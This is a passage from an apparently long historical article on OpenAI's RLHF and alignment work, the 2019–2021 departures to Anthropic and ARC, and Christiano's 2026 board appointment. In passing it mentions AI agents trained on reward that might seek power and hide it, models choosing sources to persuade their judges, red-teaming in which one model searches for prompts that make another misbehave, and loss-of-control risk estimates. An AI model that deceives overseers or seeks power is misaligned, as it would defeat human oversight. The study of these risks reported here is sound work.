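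Accounts of Christiano's position conflict. Mallaby writes that Christiano, Amodei and Irving favoured aggressive scaling. Ngo reports that Christiano told him he had not supported scaling GPT-2, and Ngo understands that Christiano opposed the strategy internally. No public document from the time settles the matter. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he had wanted to train language models on human feedback from 2017. He built a prototype that year with Radford's help, but it did not look promising enough to expand. He had planned to finish a full version in the first half of 2018 and a first amplification prototype by about the end of that year. He wrote that Irving had more conviction about language models. Christiano could have wanted to train language models on human feedback and still opposed making them much larger.

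### Whether the research needed them

Later results support part of Amodei's argument, since oversight experiments with AI systems did need much stronger models than OpenAI had in 2018. Christiano had expected debate and task splitting to start giving interesting results on models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he said in a comment on his post that he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

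But the need for stronger models could also be a reason to wait. Christiano found this the most compelling argument that his work had little impact: since the follow-up methods did not work well on GPT-3, the team could have studied methods suited to small models until somebody else built larger ones. Stronger models would have helped the research whoever built them. Building them at OpenAI was safety work only if having them sooner, or having more careful developers build them, was worth speeding up everyone else.

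It is uncertain how soon others would have built giant models. Hao concluded that only OpenAI would have done it. Google's leaders, for example, adopted a proposal by their head of research, Jeff Dean, to pool computing power for one such model only after ChatGPT alarmed them. Ngo thinks Hao gives too little weight to the falling price of computation, which would have let more organisations afford these models. Hao's examples suggest that OpenAI was early, perhaps by years, but they cannot show that nobody else would have built them later.

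Publishing the scaling laws made it easier for others to follow. Ngo originally criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back even that paper. He retracted the criticism after one reader pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed publication for about six months, and another reported hearing from "a well-placed source" that Amodei had opposed publishing it. The second claim is hearsay from an anonymous source.

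Ngo also remembers colleagues at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. He doubts that they were sincere, because people afraid of reinforcement learning should have hesitated to apply it to language models, yet safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all did. Language models may still have real safety advantages, even if some people used them as an excuse. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied to Ngo that current models write out much of their reasoning in readable language and mostly refrain from causing havoc, and that both are probably due largely to their origin as language models.

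When Irving later explained why he had joined the UK's AI Security Institute, he wrote that safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up progress. He thought the arguments for doing it were often correct but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

### Was RLHF alignment research?

Ngo argues that very little distinguishes the team's language-model work from what a far-sighted person interested only in capabilities would have done. Christiano and his colleagues called RLHF a first step towards better oversight, but Ngo thinks the next step essentially never came.

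In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defends the work on RLHF as a first step. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in what might go wrong if it worked. He wanted to remove that obstacle. Debate and similar methods also require a system to learn from expensive judgements, so the team could not have built them without solving the same engineering problems. Researchers can also use a working system to see which predicted failures occur. Christiano added that progress on RLHF should not count as progress on alignment unless it addresses an important failure.

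By his account, the follow-up paper on summaries brought the method to the point where it seemed ready for production. Some of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products, and Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team.

Over-optimization is the best example of a problem the work taught researchers about but that a developer who only wanted better summaries might not have measured. One reader of Ngo's essay pointed out that Yudkowsky, a critic of Christiano's wider plan, had praised the 2020 paper on summaries because the researchers realised their method would break down under too much optimization and then measured how much it could take. Yudkowsky called this unprecedented at the time. Ngo said this moved him a little towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

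The debate training of 2026 used the same basic arrangement with an added opponent, so his claim that there was no next step is too strong. But those experiments came years after RLHF had become a commercial method, and their results were mixed.

The justification for WebGPT was weaker from the start. Ngo remembers John Schulman arguing that models able to look things up would be more honest. Another former member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team remembers telling everyone involved that this was not a good reason to expect the project to help. Both wrote down these first-hand memories about five years later. The finished model gave true answers more often than GPT-3, but looking up correct facts does not necessarily make a model more likely to report the information it has. The paper's warning that a model might choose sources to persuade its judges was more directly related to the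 alignment problem than the browsing itself.

### How much difference human feedback made

In 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched, Christiano wrote that RLHF was not very important commercially and that imitation worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment.

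Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users, made it easy to try, and surprised people who had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training it by imitation on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. The two men and Ngo drew on several comparisons between models, and the group's 2020 experiments provide another:

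| Comparison | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (1.3B) and GPT-3 (175B) | OpenAI's labellers preferred the smaller model | It also learned from written examples, and it may have fitted the labellers' tastes |
| Two versions of GPT-3.5, the newer one trained with RLHF | Christiano saw a real but modest improvement | The older version had also learned from outputs that people rated highly, and the training data may have differed |
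| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "Sydney", and ChatGPT | Sydney behaved much more erratically | Microsoft may have trained it badly, and users could manipulate it through web pages |
| Summaries from a 1.3B model with human feedback and a larger model trained by imitation | Preferred to human-written summaries 61% and 43% of the time | The human-written summaries were a modest standard to imitate |

Ngo cited the InstructGPT result in arguing against Christiano. He quoted OpenAI's statement that labellers preferred the small model to "a 175B GPT-3 model" and added in brackets that the larger model had had supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, which OpenAI's sentence does not mention. This detail matters because a plain GPT-3 would have lacked both the examples and the reinforcement learning, so the comparison could not have shown which had helped.

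Barnes told Ngo that the result was probably inflated because the model had been trained on the labellers' preferences. Ngo accepted that correcting for this might greatly reduce the hundredfold difference in size, but he still thought it suspicious that Christiano's defence did not mention such a prominent result.

The Sydney comparison is even weaker. Ngo states as a fact that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, but when Habryka made the same argument in 2023, he said he was relying on guesses by the writer Gwern. Another participant in that discussion replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways earlier models without RLHF did not, which suggests poor training of some other kind.

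The summaries are the best test because the larger model had every advantage except human feedback. The result is evidence against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well, at least where good examples are scarce. But WebGPT improved more from picking the best of 64 answers than from reinforcement learning. Developers without RLHF could therefore have used human comparisons in simpler ways, as Christiano expected them to.

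### What others would have done

Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. He thought Schulman, who led the team behind ChatGPT, would have done it or found something equally good. Habryka did not accept this example, because Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have stopped if someone had argued that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted to see an organisation without ties to Christiano develop the method independently.

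DeepMind does not meet that standard because Irving led its work on Sparrow, a chatbot that used RLHF in 2022. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, recalled expecting it to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy". His doubts suggest that another company might have taken longer without Irving, but they are evidence from only one company.

A reader of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* concluded, more harshly, that the work's effect was neutral if others would have done it anyway and harmful if they would not. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, as it does in most of science, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair reply, but if the team gets credit for starting alignment experiments earlier, it also has to answer for chatbots arriving earlier. In a comment on Ngo's essay, one reader called it "a kind of accounting fraud"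 to count only the benefits.

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020. Over four years, 0.3 per cent is about four days, which matches his guess that he had brought powerful AI a few days closer. He and Habryka disagreed less about ChatGPT than their first exchange suggested. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the new money to go directly towards AGI and feared a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share four to eight weeks or more. All these numbers are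 guesses, and neither man had a method for checking them.

### Progress delayed or progress stored up

Part of Christiano's defence was that slowing AI down would cause a faster jump later. Safety researchers call the stored-up potential for such a jump an overhang. For example, if the supply of computer chips doubles every two years and researchers discover a powerful method four years later than they could have, they have four times as many chips to run it on and can make four years' worth of growth in one step. Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen when systems were close to being dangerous, so he wanted progress at that stage to be slow.

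Ngo considers this reasoning slippery because it can justify speeding up almost anything. One person speeds up algorithms and assumes chips will limit progress, while another speeds up investment and assumes something else will. If safety researchers push on every input, nothing is left to limit progress. Early progress also helps produce later progress. He remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would reduce an overhang of computing power. When he later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. The plans contradict the argument, but they don't prove what Altman believed when he made it.

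One reader defended a narrower version of the argument. Everyone agrees that faster work now brings dangerous systems sooner, but the reader argued that fewer chips would exist when they arrived, so the last and most dangerous stage would take longer. This argument fails to the extent that early success makes companies build more chips, and AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Marks, who otherwise found Christiano's defence mostly solid, thought the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect.

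Ngo mainly objects that these comparisons with imaginary histories are so hard to check that people can use them to justify work they already wanted to do. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

### Criticising an employer

Ngo also faults Christiano for not criticising OpenAI publicly while he worked there, and makes the same criticism of himself and most of its other alignment researchers. People trusted Christiano's judgement, so his presence and his silence made OpenAI's strategy look better than he may have thought it was.

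The issue returned in September 2026, when Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. Ngo objected that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with less integrity. He gave up his membership of Constellation, a group in which he considered Christiano's views the biggest influence on strategy.

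When readers questioned him, Christiano publicly confirmed for the first time that he had signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company. He held no OpenAI shares by the time he joined the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agreement is a reason not to treat a former employee's silence about OpenAI as approval, though it does not explain Christiano's silence while he was an employee and did not stop him from criticising his own work on RLHF.

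### The charter and Microsoft's veto

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project committed to safety that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The promise was meant to prevent a race in which the leading developers neglect safety to stay ahead.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that OpenAI had weakened this promise a year after making it. Their sources included more than 200 pages of Amodei's notes, which, according to Tech Brew, show that he had argued for the "merge and assist" clause. According to their account, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026), Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during negotiations over Microsoft's investment in 2019. Preserving the clause was at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new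 provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

According to this account, Altman denied that the provision existed even after Amodei had read it aloud to him, and Amodei got another colleague to confirm it. Altman told The New Yorker that he did not remember this, which neither confirms nor denies that the provision was in the contract. Amodei's notes are written evidence, but they give only his side of the dispute, and he now runs a competing company.

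If OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to merge with another project, it could still have stopped competing or shared its research without that permission, but it could not have promised to merge with a safer project, which was the most complete form of help. Amodei's figure of 80 per cent is therefore a judgement about how much of the charter's value depended on the ability to make that promise.

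Records also conflict over how Holden Karnofsky, a board member and Amodei's brother-in-law, voted on OpenAI's new structure, in which a nonprofit owned a company that limited investors' profits. Karnofsky objected that the structure undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time record a vote against it, but the official minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

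In another case, staff objections had more effect. OpenAI's leaders discussed a fund-raising idea, known internally as the "countries plan", that would have played governments against one another. Jack Clark, then policy director, described its aim as making it dangerous for a country not to give OpenAI money. Executives raised the plan with at least one potential donor, then dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says he was not serious about the idea, but The New Yorker based its account on documents from the time as well as interviews. Page Hedley, a policy adviser, said the risk of losing staff seemed to matter more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers.

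### GPT-3 becomes a product

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an interface that let other companies send it text and receive its output. Customers never received the model itself, so OpenAI could watch for misuse and withdraw access, which it could not do with the published GPT-2. But the commercial launch undermined Amodei's argument that OpenAI could build larger models quickly and then hold them back.

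According to Hao, several people, including Amodei, complained to individual board members about how Altman had handled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3. They believed he had let critics think they could influence these decisions until it was too late to change them. Hao also reports that GPT-3's release increased interest in large language models at Google, DeepMind, Facebook and several Chinese companies, though most of their executives invested heavily only after ChatGPT. If this journalist's reconstruction is right, Amodei's plan overlooked that leading the work of building a model did not let him control when OpenAI sold access to it.

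The notes that The New Yorker obtained also describe a meeting some months after the Microsoft dispute. Altman told Amodei and his sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy, that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied saying this. Someone briefed on the exchange said Altman then denied making the claim. Altman recalls accusing the siblings only of "political behavior".

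## The departures of 2019–2021

Between 2019 and early 2021, the two researchers who had led OpenAI's oversight work left, as did the executives above them. Irving went to DeepMind, and Christiano founded a nonprofit. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and about ten colleagues started Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors.

| Left OpenAI | Person | Work at OpenAI | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
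| 2019 | Geoffrey Irving | Led the Reflection team | DeepMind |
| December 2020 | Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | Anthropic |
| December 2020 | Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | Anthropic |
| Around the end of 2020 | Chris Olah | Led interpretability | Anthropic |
| Around the end of 2020 | Jack Clark | Policy director | Anthropic |
| Around the end of 2020 | Tom Brown | Led the engineering of GPT-3 | Anthropic |
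| Around the end of 2020 | Sam McCandlish | Led the scaling-law research with Kaplan | Anthropic |
| January 2021 | Paul Christiano | Led the Reflection team after Irving | Alignment Research Center (ARC) |
| February 2021 | Amanda Askell | Policy research | Anthropic |

### Irving takes debate to DeepMind

Irving left before he had earned any shares in OpenAI. He wrote that he had never promised not to criticise the company, in a reply to *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post about OpenAI's departure agreements.

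Irving told 80,000 Hours about a disagreement with Dario Amodei that went back to 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well when made larger. Irving expected the model's behaviour to change sharply somewhere above human level, where developers have no training examples, and was not confident that the change would be for the better. He later saw a small failure of this kind at DeepMind. Researchers had trained the chatbot Sparrow to answer factual questions without racism, but when they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving told these stories to explain why he is less optimistic than the AI companies, not why he changed jobs.

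At DeepMind, Irving led the scalable alignment team and kept working towards debate. Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, discussed three of his projects there. In the first, one language model looked for prompts that would make another misbehave. In the second, GopherCite, a model backed up its claims with citations, much as WebGPT did. The third concerned how uncertain a reward model should be about its own scores. Irving also brought cross-examination to DeepMind, where a job advertisement, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment*, describes it as a training scheme that could include a search for flaws like the one in the first project. In 2026 he was still looking for an answer to obfuscated arguments, by then at Resolution, a research organisation he had co-founded.

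### The announcement of December 2020

OpenAI's staff learned at a meeting in December 2020 that Dario Amodei was leaving. OpenAI (2020) announced his departure publicly on 29 December, writing that he and "a handful" of colleagues, whom it did not name, were planning a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. Altman said he looked forward to working with them for years to come. Amodei thanked Altman and told staff that everyone in the field shared the goal of safe AGI and had to work together.

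Clark and Olah announced on Twitter that they were leaving too. Readers of the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* worked out most of the other names from social media and LinkedIn profiles. They found that Brown, McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann had gone, and that Daniela Amodei had apparently left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Askell in February. Not everyone who left that winter joined the new company. Jacob Jackson, for example, started his own project. After Anthropic was announced publicly in 2021, one reader estimated in the thread that 90 per cent of the people it discussed were working at the company.

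Readers also asked what would happen to Christiano's team. News followed that Christiano had also left, and then that Jan Leike had joined OpenAI to lead alignment.

### Did the alignment team leave for Anthropic?

Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* disputes the common claim that OpenAI's alignment team left to found Anthropic. Of the seven members of the Reflection team at the end of 2020, four were still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none were at Anthropic. OpenAI also kept hiring. Hilton estimated that in 2022 it had about 30 researchers working on alignment, 15 on policy and 100 on making models more capable. The 30 included people who worked on the behaviour of OpenAI's existing products, so the figure is not directly comparable with the seven of 2020.

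Hilton's count is accurate but misleading about what OpenAI lost. Christiano is counted as just one of three departures, although he led the team. The count also excludes everyone who directed or supported the team from elsewhere in the company, including Dario Amodei.

In the replies to Hilton's post, Howie Lempel accepted the numbers and listed who else had gone:

- **Management:** Daniela Amodei, whose LinkedIn profile said she had overseen the safety and policy teams, and Dario Amodei, who had built several of the long-term safety teams.
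- **Other safety staff:** Olah, and Henighan, who had worked on technical safety outside the Reflection team.
- **Policy:** Clark, Askell and Danny Hernandez, who had measured the growth of computation with Amodei.
- **Language models:** Brown, McCandlish and Kaplan, who had only been a consultant to OpenAI.

Holden Karnofsky had also left OpenAI's board, though Lempel noted that Helen Toner had since joined it. Lempel warned that he had almost no inside knowledge of OpenAI and did not know why these people had left. He had searched less thoroughly for people who had joined than for those who had left, but he named Leike, Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, who all cared about alignment.

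Oliver Habryka made a related objection. As he understood it, many people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety but worked there as engineers or in other roles, so counting only the alignment team would leave them out. He had heard that Amodei took two of OpenAI's four top engineers with him, but he did not know the details and said he might be wrong about all of this.

The common statement is therefore false of the Reflection team, whose remaining members continued its research, but much closer to the truth about the people who ran safety at OpenAI. The two executives, the head of interpretability, and the policy director all left for Anthropic within a few months, and the head of the Reflection team went elsewhere. Leike didn't move to Anthropic until 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic*, he had accused OpenAI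 of letting safety fall behind "shiny products". Some people may be confusing his move with the earlier departures.

Hilton later had doubts about his post, which Altman and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had reviewed in draft. Soon after publishing it, he added that the count was not meant to give a complete picture of the split. In December 2023 he regretted mentioning Anthropic at all, since his point had only been that OpenAI could still do alignment research. In March 2026 he added a warning that many of the post's claims no longer held and that he had given up many of its opinions. He also warned that OpenAI and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". He did not withdraw the headcount, which rests on a published list of authors. The warning bears more on the post's favourable opinions, such as his belief that OpenAI's leaders cared about reducing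 the risk of human extinction.

### Why Anthropic's founders left

In December 2020, OpenAI's only explanation for the departures was that Amodei's group wanted to do more research and less product development. By contrast, the same announcement put Murati in charge of research, products and partnerships together, in order to integrate OpenAI's research, products and safety work more closely. Altman nevertheless said that the company's focus on research, especially on safety, had "never been stronger".

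The Decoder's account is less friendly than OpenAI's. It describes the founders as a breakaway group that objected to OpenAI's more commercial focus after Microsoft became involved in 2019. OpenAI's account also concerns products, but describes a preference rather than a protest. The Decoder also calls Dario Amodei OpenAI's former head of safety, although he was vice president of research when he left. Descriptions like this may help explain why people think the alignment team went with him.

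A former employee who replied to Hilton's post gave another reason. This person thought OpenAI had sped up AI development and had not taken the downsides seriously enough. The reply said that many safety-minded staff had objected to particular decisions, and that their objections were "ultimately related to many departures". It did not name the decisions or the people.

Dario Amodei may have left because he objected to how OpenAI used its models. Selling access to GPT-3 went against his plan to hold large models back, and this explanation also fits The Decoder's account. It seems unlikely that he left because OpenAI was building models too fast, since he had led the work on GPT-3 himself. His disputes with Altman over the charter and Microsoft's veto suggest that he had also stopped trusting Altman. Both reasons could have applied, but the founders may not all have shared them. Olah's reasons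 for leaving an interpretability team may have had little to do with Microsoft.

The founders' politeness at the time is weak evidence of how serious the disagreement was. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in the replies to *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI* that she was confident OpenAI had released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. The exceptions she knew of were mutual agreements, which also barred OpenAI from disparaging the former employee, and she thought Anthropic's leaders probably had such agreements. If she was right, both sides had legal reasons to say little about the split for years afterwards.

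### Christiano and the Alignment Research Center

In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session that began on 30 April 2021, Christiano said he had left OpenAI mainly to work on theory. He had always expected to return to theory and thought OpenAI was not the best place for it. He said he would probably have gone sooner, but Irving's departure had left him managing the alignment team.

He was reluctant to speak for the others who had left. His leaving at about the same time was not a complete coincidence, but the connection he described was indirect. Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had gone, so staying was less useful to him and talking to people outside was more useful. The departures had also led OpenAI to reorganise its safety work, which he thought was a good time to change his team's management. He added that this last reason might be a rationalisation.

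Christiano had spent years at OpenAI helping to build a team that would apply the best available alignment methods to the strongest models. He was pleased that it still existed under Leike, and he did not present his exit as a protest. He thought that even if alignment was not especially hard, AI development might go wrong because people did a poor job under pressure, and that a practised team was the best protection against this. If alignment did need big new ideas, such a team could test and adopt them. He still thought OpenAI was a good place to do this work, though he noted that he was less well informed than he had been a few months earlier.

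Christiano (2021) introduced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on 27 April in *Announcing the alignment research center*. He described it as a nonprofit for research on intent alignment, which means making AI systems try to do what people want. According to ARC's *ARC is hiring!*, its research staff in early 2022 were Christiano and Mark Xu, who hoped to add one or two more people. They were looking for alignment methods that would keep working however large models became and however they worked internally. Experiments with existing models cannot show that a method will do this, so the work was mostly theoretical.

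At ARC, Christiano continued the work on inaccessible information that he had begun at OpenAI. In April 2021 he estimated that he had about a 50 per cent chance of finding an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should align powerful systems. He said most people around him were doubtful but happy for him to try.

Barnes was still at OpenAI when ARC began and joined it later. There she switched from designing debate rules to testing whether AI models had dangerous abilities. Her evaluation project later separated from ARC and became METR, an independent organisation.

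### What stayed at OpenAI

The work on human feedback that led to InstructGPT continued at OpenAI, as did the study of book summaries. By August 2022 OpenAI had also published research on models that criticise their own outputs to help people judge them. This was the closest the remaining team had come to debate, though the models did not have to answer an opponent.

Hilton wrote that most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after the split. Several of Olah's former colleagues stayed, but most of them had moved to other subjects, while Olah continued the work at Anthropic. McCandlish and Kaplan took their experience in scaling research to Anthropic, but they had already published their formulas, and OpenAI kept the models, the computers and many of the engineers. Clark and Askell continued their work at Anthropic on AI policy and on how language models should behave.

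### Christiano returns to OpenAI

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI Group, appointed Christiano to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards. He kept his post as a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. To avoid a conflict of interest, he agreed to stay out of the center's work on OpenAI and all its evaluations of AI models.

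OpenAI and California's attorney general confirmed in a memorandum that the committee has the formal power to require safety measures and even halt the release of a model. People who discussed the appointment on LessWrong doubted this would be enough. One pointed out that a company can ignore its own governance rules. Another argued that most of the danger comes from training models and using them internally, before any release.

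Christiano said he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of a catastrophe if it acted well, and because the committee had a difficult job at a critical time. He thought companies might fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that six months of automated research could then bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer was invented. He also worried that training AI agents to maximize reward might lead them to seek power and hide what they were doing. He wanted developers to slow down when necessary, publish evidence about the risks and work towards common safety standards.

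He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He wrote that outsiders should judge every AI developer by behaviour and results they can check.

Ngo saw this restraint as the problem. He thought the main lesson of the past decade was how thoroughly AI companies had captured the AI safety movement, and that people who wanted to prevent this had to speak honestly about those companies. He argued that associating with OpenAI in effect committed Christiano to not speaking honestly about them.

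Christiano had foreseen a version of this criticism. In the 2021 session, someone asked him to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the long-term future and explain what had happened. One of his answers was that he had provided "social cover for irresponsible projects that want to pretend they are contributing to alignment".

One reader replied to Ngo that it may be useful for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and speak less freely in public, as long as others remain independent. Christiano has kept some of that freedom, since he criticised the whole industry, including OpenAI, when he joined. But much of a director's work is confidential, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether he is influencing OpenAI or only lending it his reputation.
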